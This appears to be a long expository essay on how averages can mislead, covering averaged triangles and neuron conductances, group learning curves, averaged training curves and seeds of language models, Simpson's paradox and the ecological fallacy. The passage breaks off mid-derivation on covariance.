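Cournot's objection to the average man was stronger than those in Daniels's note. He warned that if you average the parts of a complicated system separately, the averages may not fit together. His example was right-angled triangles. If you average each side across triangles of different shapes, the three averages don't form a right-angled triangle.

A triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 is right-angled, since 9 + 16 = 25, and so is one with sides of 12, 5 and 13, since 144 + 25 = 169. Averaging their sides in order gives 7.5, 4.5 and 9. These sides form a triangle, but it is not right-angled like the two that were averaged, because 7.5² + 4.5² is 76.5 and 9² is 81. Its largest angle is about 94 degrees.

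If you average the corresponding sides of several right-angled triangles, the longest side always comes out too long for the resulting triangle to be right-angled, unless all the triangles have the same shape.

The angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees, and so do their means. In this example the mean angles are about 52, 38 and 90 degrees, which form a right-angled triangle, but its sides are not in the same proportions as the mean sides. The longer of its two short sides is 1.29 times the other, whereas the ratio for the mean sides is 1.67. Cournot added that the areas don't match either. The two triangles have areas of 6 and 30, so the mean area is 18, but the triangle with the mean sides has an area of 16.8.

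The difference between the sides and the angles follows from a general rule. Each case can be represented as a point, with one coordinate for each measurement. Mathematicians call a set of points convex if the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. A solid disc is convex, while a ring is not. The mean of two points is halfway along the line between them, so in a convex set it is also a member. The mean of three points is on the line between the third point and the mean of the first two, so it is a member too, and the same argument extends to any number of points. If a set is not convex, some members have a gap between them, and an average can land in that gap.

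If a condition only adds measurements or multiplies them by fixed numbers, the cases that meet it form a convex set, so their average meets it too. The averaged angles of the triangles still sum to 180 degrees, for example, because the sum of the means is the mean of the sums. A condition that involves squares or products, such as a² + b² = c² for right-angled triangles, usually describes a curved set, and averages tend to lie outside it. Whether the average is possible can also depend on which quantity you average. If you average the squares of the triangles' sides and then take square roots, you get sides of about 8.7, 4.5 and 9.8, which do form a right-angled triangle.

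An average of 2.1 children per family also fails the convexity test, because families have whole numbers of children and an average can fall between them. This is harmless because nobody needs a real family to match the average.

Cournot applied his point to living things. If you measured the organs of many animals of one species, he wrote, the means would probably be incompatible with each other and with the conditions of the animal's life. He concluded that the average man was "simply impossible", then weakened the claim to say that nothing so far entitled anyone to think him possible. He was right to weaken it, because his argument shows only that an average man might be impossible. He didn't name a relation between human organs that the averages would break.

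Height and weight illustrate Cournot's point. If all men had the same build, weight would rise with the cube of height, so averaging a man of 160 cm with a man of 200 cm would give a man 180 cm tall and about 4% too heavy for his build. With the actual spread of heights in the Air Force survey, the excess is only about 0.4%, or 300 grams on a man of 80 kilograms. Real men of the same height differ in weight by far more than that. For measurements like these, Cournot was right in principle, but the error is too small to matter. It becomes serious when the cases are widely spread and the parts have to work together closely.

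### Nerve cells and their averages

Nerve cells meet both conditions. A nerve cell produces electrical signals by letting sodium, potassium and calcium ions through its outer membrane. The maximal conductance for each kind of current is how readily the cell can pass it. To simulate a particular type of cell, researchers have often measured these conductances in several animals and put the means into the model. If the model doesn't behave like the cell, they adjust the numbers within the measured spread.

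Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues measured three potassium conductances in 22 preparations of one identifiable type of nerve cell from the crab *Cancer borealis* (*Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, 2002). Each conductance varied about three- or fourfold, although this type of cell has a characteristic firing pattern.

To see what averaging does to such data, they made 2,000 model cells, each with five randomly chosen conductances. They picked out the 164 that fired in bursts with exactly one spike, or electrical pulse, per burst. These stood in for recordings of the same cell in 164 animals. They then averaged each conductance over the 164 cells, but a model with those averages fired three spikes per burst.

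This happens because a second spike requires enough sodium current to start it and, before that, enough of a certain potassium current to bring the voltage back down after the first spike. If either current is too weak, the cell spikes only once. A one-spike cell can therefore have high sodium conductance and low potassium conductance, the reverse, or low values of both. On a graph of sodium against potassium conductance, these cells form an L. Their mean lies in the empty space between the arms, where both conductances are high enough for more than one spike.

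Two of the model cells each fired one spike, although one had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in millisiemens per square centimetre) and the other had 50 and 100. Their average conductances are 225 and 60. Another model had almost exactly these values, though its remaining conductances were different, and it fired more than one spike.

Unlike the average airman, the average cell lies in a region with no members of the group. A cell with those five conductances fires three spikes, so searching more one-spike cells would not turn up a match. Values near the mean don't work much better. Golowasch and colleagues made another 500 models from points within about one standard deviation of the mean, allowing for how the conductances vary together, and only 28% fired one spike. Putting the conductances on another scale doesn't rescue the average either, though rescaling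 works for the triangles, because the cells still form an L however you stretch the two axes.

The usual checks would not have revealed the problem, because neither the sodium nor the potassium conductance fell into two separate groups on its own. Both tended to be low. The L appears only if you plot the two against each other, which requires measuring both in the same cell. A laboratory that measured sodium conductance in some cells and potassium conductance in others could not make that plot, however many cells it used.

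The 164 model cells varied because the researchers had picked their conductances at random, so the study doesn't show how often averaging fails for real cells. Golowasch and colleagues said they didn't know. Averaging all the two-spike cells did produce a two-spike cell, and the same was true for the cells with more spikes. But the researchers suspected that averaging fails more often than people think, and that some of the fine-tuning modellers do to correct for measurement error may really be compensating for those failures.

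Marder, who co-wrote the paper, returned to the result twenty years later and connected it with pooled groups. If some people in a brain-scanning study use one area and the rest use another, the average image may show both areas active, a pattern that occurs in nobody's brain. The problem with the one-spike cells is slightly different, because they shade into each other around the corner of the L, so there may be no natural place to divide them. Both cases require looking at which values occur together in the same individual.

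Even an average model that behaves correctly can mislead. Alonso and Marder (2019), in *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior*, compared six model cells with similar bursts, whose conductances differed by as much as threefold. The cells responded quite differently when the researchers disturbed them, for instance by gradually removing one of the currents. A single model can give only one of these responses. Marder also describes a rhythm in the stomach nerves of living crabs that keeps its pattern between 7 and 23°C in virtually every animal. At higher temperatures it breaks down differently in each animal, as you would expect if each crab produces the rhythm with its own mixture of conductances.

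### Choosing a real case from the middle

If you need an example that works, you can choose an actual member of the group, such as the medoid, which is the member with the smallest total distance from all the others. If we add a triangle with sides of 8, 6 and 10 to the two above and treat the three sides as coordinates, its distances from the other two add up to 12.4. The totals for those two are 17.2 and 19.4, so the new triangle is the medoid. It has a right angle because every triangle in the group does. Likewise, the medoid of the 164 one-spike cells fires one spike, whatever shape the cells make on the graph.

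Like Bernard's type, a medoid is a real case, but you find it by calculation rather than by the experimenter's opinion. Deciding how to measure distance still requires judgement. If you record height in millimetres and weight in kilograms, differences in height will affect the distance far more than differences in weight. Dividing each measurement by its standard deviation avoids this, but it treats every measurement as equally important, when some may matter more than others to a cell's firing.

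A medoid is a good choice for a simulation, a teaching example or finding a live model to fit clothes on, because the features have to be compatible with one another. It's a poor choice for anything that depends on a total. The medoid of the five hospital stays described earlier is 3 days, and a manager who multiplied that by five would plan for 15 days of bed use instead of 25. A medoid also includes the peculiarities of a single case, including any measurement errors, which an average would partly cancel.

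A single central case, even a real one such as a medoid, also can't show how much the other cases vary. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) objected that averaging animals together treats the differences between them as experimental noise, when they may be an essential feature of the nervous system. This is Edgeworth's distinction between copies of one original and different originals. Prinz and her colleagues instead kept many models of a three-cell network. They searched for combinations of cell properties and connection strengths that produced a rhythm within the range recorded from 99 lobsters, and found that very different combinations could produce one. Researchers can use such a collection to simulate the effects of heat or a poison on every model and count how many fail.

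## Average curves whose shape no individual shows

A group learning curve plots the group's average performance on each trial. Every point on it can be correct even though no individual's curve has that shape. This is clearest when learning is sudden. If one person's curve jumps at trial 4 and another's jumps at trial 12, the average of the two has two half-sized jumps. The set of single-jump curves is therefore not convex, which means that an average of curves in the set can fall outside it.

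### Five rats that each learn in one trial

Suppose five rats learn to press a lever when a tone sounds. Each rat ignores the tone at first, then starts pressing on every trial. They start at trials 4, 7, 9, 12 and 18.

| Trials | Rats pressing | Group mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0 | 0% |
| 4–6 | 1 | 20% |
| 7–8 | 2 | 40% |
| 9–11 | 3 | 60% |
| 12–17 | 4 | 80% |
| 18 onwards | 5 | 100% |

The group seems to learn slowly, although no rat was ever at 20% or 60%. The mean at any trial is the share of rats that have started by that trial, so the group curve is the cumulative distribution of the starting times. The curve is a staircase with five rats but would look smooth with five hundred. Its steepness depends on how many rats start at about the same time, not on how quickly any of them learns.

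Five rats that learned gradually would be expected to produce the same group curve if each had a 20% chance of pressing at trial 4, a 40% chance at trial 7 and so on. You need at least two trials from the same rat to tell the two groups apart, because on any one trial a rat either presses or doesn't. At trials 9 and 10, three of the sudden learners press both times and two press neither time. If each gradual learner has an independent 60% chance of pressing on each of those trials, it has a 48% chance of pressing exactly once.

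One remedy is a backward learning curve, which numbers each rat's trials from the point at which it solved the task, so that all five rats jump together and the average jumps too. But the experimenter has to decide when a rat has solved the task, and that decision can create the jump. Suppose rats press at random half the time, and the experimenter lines up their trials at the start of each rat's first run of five presses. The average is then 100% for five trials, and the trial just before is always a miss, although no rat has learned anything. The jump is believable only if the rats keep pressing after those five trials.

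Another remedy is to average sideways. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* illustrates this with five people whose error rates rise equally steeply as problems get harder, but from different starting points. Averaging their error rates at each level of difficulty gives a much shallower curve than anyone's. Averaging sideways means finding the difficulty at which each person reaches a given error rate, such as 10%, and averaging those difficulties. Repeating this for other error rates gives exactly the curve of the person in the middle. For the five rats, the average starting trial is 10, so the sideways average is a single jump at trial 10.

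This method works when the curves have the same shape and differ only in their position along the axis. It fails for a rat that never learns, because that rat has no starting trial to average. The method is popular for response times, but its estimates are no better than those from more ordinary methods, as the Psychonomic Society article points out. The article recommends hierarchical models instead, which give each person their own curve and estimate how the curves vary across the group.

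### When every learner improves at a constant rate

Averaging also distorts gradual learning. Suppose two learners start at 100 errors, and one halves their errors every session while the other cuts them by 10%. After one session they make 50 and 90 errors, so the mean is 70. The next three means are 53, 42.7 and 35.9. The mean falls by 30% in the first session, then by 24%, 19% and 16%, which looks like learning that slows down, even though each learner keeps improving by a constant percentage. This happens because the faster learner soon makes few errors, so the slower one accounts for a growing share of the group's errors.

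Both learners follow exponential curves, so each learner's errors fall by a constant proportion from one session to the next. Psychologists have often reported power curves instead, in which errors are proportional to practice time raised to a fixed negative power and the proportional improvement shrinks with practice. The average of many exponential curves with different rates can be very close to a power curve.

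For one common distribution of rates, you can work out the average exactly. Let a learner's error rate after practice time *t* be e^(−μ*t*), where μ is that learner's own rate. Let the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities, with shape *a* and scale *b*. The number of learners with a rate near μ is then proportional to

μ^(*a*−1) e^(−μ/*b*).

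To average the error rates, multiply this by e^(−μ*t*) and add up over all values of μ. The product has the same form as before, with 1/*b* replaced by *t* + 1/*b*. Since the integral of μ^(*a*−1) e^(−*c*μ) over all positive μ is proportional to *c*^(−*a*), the mean error rate is

*p*(*t*) = [(*t* + 1/*b*) / (1/*b*)]^(−*a*) = (1 + *bt*)^(−*a*).

Once *bt* is large, this is practically a power curve, and doubling the practice divides the errors by 2^*a*.

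With *a* and *b* both equal to 1, the average learning rate is 1 and the mean error rate is 1/(1 + *t*). After 9 units of practice, the group's error rate is still 10%, while a learner with exactly the average learning rate has an error rate of 0.012%. Someone who mistook the group curve for a typical learner's would expect about 800 times too many errors from that learner.

The average of such curves is exactly exponential only if all the learners have the same rate. The group curve gives little information about how the rates vary. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, or follow half of a bell curve of suitable width, the average also approaches 1/*t* and differs visibly only near the start.

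### Sidman's objection and Estes's reply

Psychologists were slow to take this seriously. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on learning curves, quotes I. Krechevsky, who wrote in the 1930s that valid information about behaviour comes "only by studying the actual individual as an individual". Krechevsky thought that animals try out hypotheses before they solve a problem, so a rat's behaviour should change abruptly when it switches hypotheses. But researchers moved to testing many small animals at once and averaging their results, which the review says is partly why people came to believe that such learning is slow and gradual.

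In 1952 Murray Sidman stated the objection mathematically. Theorists wanted to infer the law of individual learning from the shape of group curves, and exponential growth was a leading candidate. Sidman showed that exponential curves with different rates do not average to an exponential curve. A perfectly exponential group curve would therefore have been evidence against exponential learning in individuals, unless they all learned at the same rate.

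William Estes, who built mathematical theories of learning, worked out in 1956 which curves are affected. He sorted them into three classes:

- Averaging leaves some curves unchanged in form, and the constants of the average curve are the means of the individual constants. Straight lines, *y* = *a* + *bt*, belong here.
- Other curves keep their form, but the constants no longer mean what they seem to. The average of log(*kt*) over two learners with *k* = 1 and *k* = 100 is log(10*t*), although the mean of *k* is 50.5.
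- The remaining curves, including exponentials with different rates, change their form.

A curve is in the first class if its constants are only added together or multiplied by fixed functions of time. The curve needn't be straight. For example, *y* = *a* + *bt*² qualifies because *t*² is the same for everybody at a given moment.

This also suggests a partial fix for exponentials. The logarithm of e^(−μ*t*) is −μ*t*, a straight line, so taking the geometric mean (averaging the logarithms and converting back) gives an exponential curve with the mean rate. This method fails if any score reaches zero, because zero has no logarithm.

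Estes agreed that nobody can infer individual curves from a group curve. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts his warning that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same mean curve. But he thought researchers could still test a theory of individuals by working out what average it predicts and comparing that with the group data.

A group's average curve can disprove a theory about individuals, even when no individual curves are available. Take the theory that every learner loses a constant proportion of errors per session, with rates that may vary in any way between learners. The group's proportional improvement is then an average of the individual rates, weighted by how many errors each learner still makes. Fast learners' share of the remaining errors shrinks, so their rates count for less over time and the group's rate can only fall or stay the same. If a large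 group lost 10% of its errors in one session and 20% in the next, the theory would be wrong whatever the distribution of rates.

*On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects* (1994) examined two standard models that psychologists use to describe how people judge similarity and confuse one stimulus with another. Both models often fitted averaged data extremely well even when they failed for every individual. A good fit to averaged data may therefore come from the averaging, and fitting the model to each individual's data as well can show whether it does.

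### Looking at one learner at a time

In 2004 Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam examined individual learning curves from several standard animal experiments: pigeons learning to peck a lit key that signalled food, rabbits and rats learning to blink at a signal, rats learning to go to a feeder, rats in a plus-shaped maze, and mice looking for a platform in a tank of water. To find when an animal changed, they added up its responses trial by trial and looked for bends in the running total. If an animal suddenly goes from responding on one trial in ten to nine in ten, the line becomes nine times as steep. The running total shows where this happened, while an average over blocks of trials obscures it.

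The group curves rose gradually, but individual animals usually went from the untrained to the trained level abruptly, often in nearly a single step. Gallistel and his colleagues concluded that the familiar smooth curve was an artefact of averaging in these experiments. They recommended measuring how long each animal takes to start responding, because the slope of the group curve doesn't show how fast any animal learns.

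More recent work with other tasks has found similar jumps. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* reports separate curves for 20 rodents. Ten first improved in the first session and ten in the second, and the change mostly took about 10 to 20 trials. Some changes may have been faster than they look, because the curves came from a sliding window of 19 trials, which tends to spread out a jump. At least eight animals also got worse again for a while, and a group average would hide these relapses if they came at different times.

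Averaging over blocks of trials can hide a jump even within one animal. If a monkey gets the first six trials of a ten-trial block wrong and the last four right, its score for the block is 40%. *Purkinje Cells in Crus I and II Encode the Visual Stimulus*, a study of monkeys learning to match pictures to hand movements, avoided averaging over blocks for this reason. The monkeys typically went from a mix of right and wrong answers to near-perfect performance in almost a single step.

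Individual animals can also learn gradually. In 2011 Justin Harris fitted curves to individual rats that were learning to approach a feeder. Responding often began late, as Gallistel's group had found, but then increased fairly gradually. Harris could also describe these rats with an ordinary gradual learning process that affects behaviour only after it passes a threshold. An abrupt change in behaviour could therefore come from gradual learning.

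People can show both patterns in the same experiment. *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning* (2025) gave participants one task with a rule to discover and another that required memorising items. The average learning curves for the two tasks were nearly identical. In the rule task, individuals guessed for many trials and then suddenly solved it, while in the memory task their accuracy rose gradually. The averages alone would not have shown that people were learning in two different ways.

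### Does forgetting follow a power curve?

Sometimes the individual data support the group curve. In 1991 John Wixted and Ebbe Ebbesen reported that forgetting follows a power curve, which means that people at first lose a large proportion of what they still remember, and later a smaller proportion. If forgetting followed an exponential curve instead, they would lose the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. Because the data were averages over people, the power curve might have been an artefact of averaging.

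Richard Anderson and Ryan Tweney made this objection in 1997 and illustrated it with two invented memory curves. One goes from 95 to 90.25 to 85.73, losing 5% each time. The other goes from 75 to 3.75 to 0.18, losing 95% each time. Their average goes from 85 to 47 to 42.96, losing 45% and then 9%. Although both curves are perfectly exponential, a power curve accounts for 93% of the variation in their average and an exponential for 84%.

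They also reanalysed published experiments, averaging the scores for successive trials with both the ordinary mean and the geometric mean. In one experiment, the better-fitting curve depended on which average was used, with the power curve fitting the ordinary means better and the exponential fitting the geometric means better. In most of the others, the power curve fitted better with either average.

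Their simulations gave the objection only limited support. They gave 20 imaginary people exponential curves, with rates that had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The power curve fitted the average better in only 5% of the simulated experiments. The rates had to vary more for averaging to distort the curve much. In the gamma example with *a* = 1, where the standard deviation is as large as the mean, the power curve fits the average better once there are more than a few people.

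Noise was more misleading. Anderson and Tweney added random errors to the scores but didn't allow any score to fall below zero. When someone has forgotten nearly everything, errors can push the score up further than down, which raises the end of the curve. With the most noise they tried, the power curve fit best in 97% of the simulated experiments.

Wixted and Ebbesen answered the objection in the same year. They compared ordinary and geometric averages of their data and found hardly any difference. Then they fitted each person's forgetting separately, and the power curve described the individuals much better than the exponential did. So averaging over people had not produced their original result, although it could have.

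This settles the question for people but not for single memories. Fitting each person's scores separately removes only the averaging across people, and each score is still an average over many words or faces, some easier to forget than others. If each memory faded exponentially at its own rate, the person's score could still follow a power curve. Herbert Simon suggested something similar in 1966, when he argued that one complex memory might have several parts that decay at different rates.

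Psychologists had long believed that people get faster with practice along a power curve. Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort ran the same check on this belief in 2000, using 7,910 series of response times from 475 people. An exponential curve fitted better than a power curve in all the unaveraged data sets, and averaging shifted the results towards the power curve. So the supposed law of practice, unlike the one for forgetting, was at least partly a product of averaging.

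### Ramps and steps in the brain

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about decisions. A monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and looks left or right to report which way most of them are going. Averaged over many trials, the firing rate of some neurons in the lateral intraparietal area rises smoothly before a look in one direction. The usual interpretation is that these neurons add up evidence until there is enough for a decision. But if a neuron jumped from a low rate to a high one at a different moment on each trial, the average would also rise smoothly, as it did for the five rats.

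It is hard to tell from one trial which is right. A neuron that fires 40 times a second produces about four spikes in a tenth of a second, and chance will often make that two or six. In 2015 Kenneth Latimer and colleagues therefore compared two statistical models, one in which the underlying rate drifted up or down, with random wobbles, until it reached a limit, and one in which it made a single jump. The jumping model fitted better for about three-quarters of the neurons that were sensitive to the monkey's choice.

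Michael Shadlen and nine colleagues objected in 2016 that the result depended on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were gathering evidence. They also argued that jumps explained existing data less well than gradual accumulation. A comparison between two models shows only which fits the data better, and a ramp model can lose because of a detail unrelated to ramping.

In 2019 David Zoltowski, working with Latimer and others from the original study, gave the ramp model a baseline firing rate and let the rate level off as it rose. The improved model accounted for roughly as many neurons as the jumping model. For many neurons, the best-fitting ramp had such large random fluctuations that it was hard to tell from a jump.

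Better recordings helped more than better models. In 2024, Natalie Steinemann and colleagues reported simultaneous recordings from hundreds of neurons in this region, which let them average over neurons within a single trial instead of over trials. The averaged signal drifted towards a decision with random fluctuations, which were related to what the monkey chose and how long it took. This is strong evidence that the population's activity ramps on individual trials.

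If the firing rates of a hundred neurons each jumped at a different moment in the same trial, their sum would still rise gradually, so a gradual rise in the sum doesn't show that every neuron ramps. But the combined signal may be what matters for how the animal reaches its decision, and in that case an average over neurons is the right measure.

### Smooth training curves of language models

Artificial neural networks also have learning curves. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is higher when it assigns a lower probability to the correct token. Researchers usually plot the mean loss over many tokens, and this curve falls smoothly for most of training.

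*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) gave an early hint that such a curve might hide separate improvements. It compared two ways of training the language model BERT. With the first, the model got better at using short and long stretches of context at about the same time. With the second, these improvements came one after another, starting with the longest stretches, and the loss fell much more smoothly. The comparison is only suggestive, because the saved copies of the first model were further apart at that point in training, which could have made separate improvements look simultaneous.

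Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for hidden jumps directly. They trained a small model, with 9 million adjustable parameters, to add pairs of three-digit numbers and tracked its loss on 5,000 individual digits of the answers. Grouping digits with similar loss curves largely separated them by position (hundreds, tens and so on), because the model learned the positions at different times. But the grouping did not isolate the digits that required carrying a 1 from the previous column. Even in the group where these were most common, they made up only 51% of the digits.

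One digit may depend on several skills, so Kangaslahti and colleagues also split up the loss on each digit. Training moves a model through a space with one dimension per parameter. To find how much movement in a given direction contributed to a change in a digit's loss, they multiplied the slope of the loss in that direction by the distance the model had just moved in it, and corrected for curvature. They added up these contributions over training and grouped the digits again, one direction at a time.

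Carries now made up 97% of the best group. In about 36% of the groups, the sharpest improvement came after step 1,000, when the mean loss had levelled off. The groups based on undivided loss showed no such late jumps. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, the same method found groups with a recognisable grammatical pattern, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

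These jumps differ a little from those of the five rats, because the full loss on the carrying digits fell fairly smoothly and the jump appeared only in the part that belonged to one direction. Any smooth curve can be written as a sum of jumps, so a sharp component is weak evidence by itself. The researchers also left out digits whose loss rose along a direction, which removed almost half of them on average. The better evidence is that the groups correspond to carrying, even though the method had no information about which digits involved a carry. The models were small, and the calculation would take a lot of computation for large ones.

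### Training runs that succeed or fail

Researchers can also average over repeated training runs of the same model. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the initial parameters and the order of the training data. Training a large model is so expensive that researchers usually have only one run at each size. They have often seen an ability appear suddenly as models get larger, and they disagree about why. Some think a model needs a certain size before it can learn the ability. Others attribute the jump to all-or-nothing scoring. If a model scores a point only when all 40 digits of an answer are right, and its accuracy per digit rises from 90% to 98%, its score rises from about 1% to 45%.

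Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, added a third explanation. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into a low-scoring cluster and a high-scoring one. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually, and so did the mean score, but the most common score jumped from low to high when successes began to outnumber failures. A researcher with only one run at each size would probably see a jump that disappears when all 200 are averaged.

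Although the mean changed smoothly with size, the successful cluster appeared abruptly, when the models reached three layers in one series and a certain width in another. Most runs at that size still failed, so someone who trained a single model would probably have concluded that it was too small for the task, when a luckier start would have been enough.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues instead used the loss on the model's worst digit in each answer, which changes continuously, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them either.

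In a counting task, mean accuracy first fell and then rose as the models got wider, although the successful runs kept getting more accurate. The mean fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded. For example, if 60% of runs succeed with an accuracy of 80% and the rest score zero, the mean is 48%. If 40% of runs succeed at the next width with an accuracy of 90%, the mean drops to 36%. The mean alone doesn't show whether wider models are worse at counting or less likely to learn it.

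To test this on a larger language model without paying for 80 complete trainings, Zhao and colleagues took the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, reset its last layers to random values and trained it further, repeating this 80 times. The new training data were mostly news text, with 10% made up of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One cluster of runs scored near 0% because the models didn't answer in the required format, and another scored 25% or more, where 25% is the score expected from guessing among four options. The runs' ordinary training losses formed a single cluster. The two clusters of scores therefore mostly show whether a model had relearned how to take the test. Partly retrained models may also vary less or more than models trained from scratch.

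A grammar experiment shows why individual runs matter. The models had to turn sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives nonsense here but works for every question in the training data. On sentences that distinguish the rules, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer models had learned the correct rule and the rest the simpler one, their mean would also have been 70%. More training examples that support the correct rule might help the six-layer models that learned the simpler one, but the three-layer models seem too small to learn either rule properly.

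## Relations that vanish or reverse when cases are pooled

Averages can also mislead about how two things are related, such as a patient's treatment and whether it works. One treatment can have the higher success rate overall even though the other does better for every kind of patient. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds in every group of cases disappears or reverses in the combined data. The statistician Edward Simpson described it in 1951, though Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed similar effects around 1900.

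### Two treatments for kidney stones

The best-known medical example is a British study, *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (1986). Of the patients it compared, 350 had open surgery and 350 had kidney stones removed through a small puncture in the back. A treatment counted as a success if, three months later, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. The puncture succeeded more often overall, but when the patients are divided by stone size, open surgery succeeded more often in each group.

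| | Open surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Large stones are harder to treat, and 75% of the surgery patients had them, compared with 23% of the puncture patients. Each treatment's overall rate is the average of its two rates above, weighted by these shares. For open surgery it is 0.25 × 93% + 0.75 × 73%, or 78%. For the puncture it is 0.77 × 87% + 0.23 × 69%, or 83%. The puncture has the higher overall rate because it was used mostly on the easier cases.

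A fairer comparison gives both treatments the same mix of patients. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) uses the mix in the whole group, 51% small stones and 49% large ones. Open surgery would then succeed in 83% of patients and the puncture in 78%, almost exactly the reverse of the original figures.

This doesn't prove that open surgery was better. If the two treatments were equally good, chance would produce an adjusted difference this large about one time in nine. The open operations also took place earlier (1972–1980) than the punctures (1980–1985), so other things besides stone size may have changed.

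A reversal can happen only if the groups differ in their chances of success and are unevenly divided between the treatments. In a large trial that assigns treatments by coin toss, both treatments get roughly the same mix of groups, so a reversal is unlikely. A reversal is impossible if one treatment's worst group does better than the other's best group, because no weighting of the groups can change the order.

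Reversals are rare in tables of random numbers, occurring in under 3% of them in simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021). But real cases are seldom divided at random. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, China had the higher death rate among known cases in every age group, but Italy had the higher rate overall because its cases were older.

### Which comparison to use

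Sometimes the overall figures are the right ones to use. Suppose the table described two drugs assigned by coin toss, with patients divided by whether their blood pressure was normal or high a month later. The second drug would have brought 270 of its 350 patients to normal blood pressure, and the first only 87. The first drug still has the higher recovery rate in both rows, but comparing patients with the same blood pressure ignores the second drug's main benefit, which is lowering blood pressure. A patient choosing between the drugs should therefore go by the overall rates and take the second.

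In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, the computer scientist Pearl (2013) uses blood pressure in the same way to show that the numbers alone aren't enough to determine which comparison is right. The counts for the stones and the drugs are identical, but the size of a stone affects the outcome and was fixed before treatment, while blood pressure is partly a result of the treatment.

Simpson had already interpreted one set of numbers in two ways. In his medical version, 8 of 13 treated men recover, compared with 4 of 7 untreated men. Among women, 12 of 27 recover with the treatment and 2 of 5 without it. The treatment seems to help both sexes slightly, but when men and women are pooled, half recover with or without it. Simpson thought the sensible conclusion was that the treatment works.

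The other version is about a pack of 52 cards that a baby has played with. Among the dirty cards, 8 of the 13 plain cards and 4 of the 7 court cards are red. Among the clean cards, 12 of the 27 plain cards and 2 of the 5 court cards are red. Plain cards are more often red in both groups, but in the whole pack exactly half of each kind are red. Here the whole pack gives the sensible answer. The baby preferred red cards and court cards, so sorting the pack by dirt creates a relation between colour and kind that the pack doesn't have.

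A rough rule is to divide cases by conditions that influence both the treatment and the outcome, and not by anything the treatment influences. Pearl's back-door criterion makes this rule exact and covers some exceptions. For example, dividing by a condition that existed before the treatment can still be wrong if that condition results from two hidden causes, one of which affects the treatment and the other the outcome.

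Pearl considers Simpson's paradox resolved, and he is right if you know what causes what. Without that knowledge, each further division of the data may reverse the answer again. In one of Pearl's examples, students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, but lower grades than non-smokers of the same age. When the comparison is between students of the same age whose parents also have similar incomes, smokers get higher grades again.

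Bernard's advice to look for the conditions behind each result needs qualifying, because some ways of dividing cases are worse than not dividing them. His nerve-root experiments avoided this problem because he had changed the dogs' condition himself.

### States and the people who live in them

Another mistake is to draw conclusions about individuals from comparisons between groups. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson illustrated this with correlations from the 1930 US census. A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 for an exact falling line to +1 for an exact rising line.

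Among individuals, the correlation between being born abroad and being illiterate was +0.12, so immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate. But states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Across the 48 states, the correlation between the share of residents born abroad and the share who were illiterate was −0.53. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where nearly everyone born in America could read.

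Two invented states of equal size illustrate the reversal. In the first, 10% of people are immigrants; 12% of immigrants and 8% of natives are illiterate. In the second, 30% of people are immigrants; 10% of immigrants and 1% of natives are illiterate. Immigrants have the higher illiteracy rate in both states, yet the second state, with three times as many immigrants, has an overall rate of 3.7%, compared with 8.4% in the first.

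A correlation between group averages can have the right sign but still be badly wrong in size as a measure of the correlation across individuals. The correlation between being black and being illiterate was 0.20 across individuals, but 0.77 across states and 0.95 across nine large regions. Most black people and most white people could read, so knowing a person's race was little help in predicting whether that person could. Averaging over millions of people removes nearly all of this individual variation and leaves the differences between regions, which included large differences in schooling.

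Drawing conclusions about individuals from relations between groups later became known as the ecological fallacy. The state-level correlations are still correct. An official deciding which states need more schools should look at the states' illiteracy rates, but those rates don't show who in each state can't read.

### Fast typists and hurried typists

The same problem arises when the "group" is one person measured many times. Good typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, but anyone who hurries makes more mistakes. Suppose a beginner makes 5, 6 and 7 errors per thousand words when typing at 30, 40 and 50 words a minute, and an expert makes 1, 2 and 3 at 70, 80 and 90. The correlation between speed and errors is +1 for each typist but −0.71 for all six results together.

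Faster typists tend to make fewer errors than slower ones, but each typist tends to make more errors when typing faster. Neither relation can be worked out from the other. An employer who wants accurate work needs the relation between people and should hire the faster typist, while a typist who wants to make fewer errors needs the relation within one person and should slow down.

To see why, write a person's speed on one occasion as *a* + *u*, where *a* is their usual speed and *u* is how far they depart from it that day. Write their errors as *b* + *v* in the same way. If the daily departures are unrelated to people's usual levels, then across many people measured once each

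cov(speed, errors) = cov(*a*, *b*) + cov(*u*, *v*).

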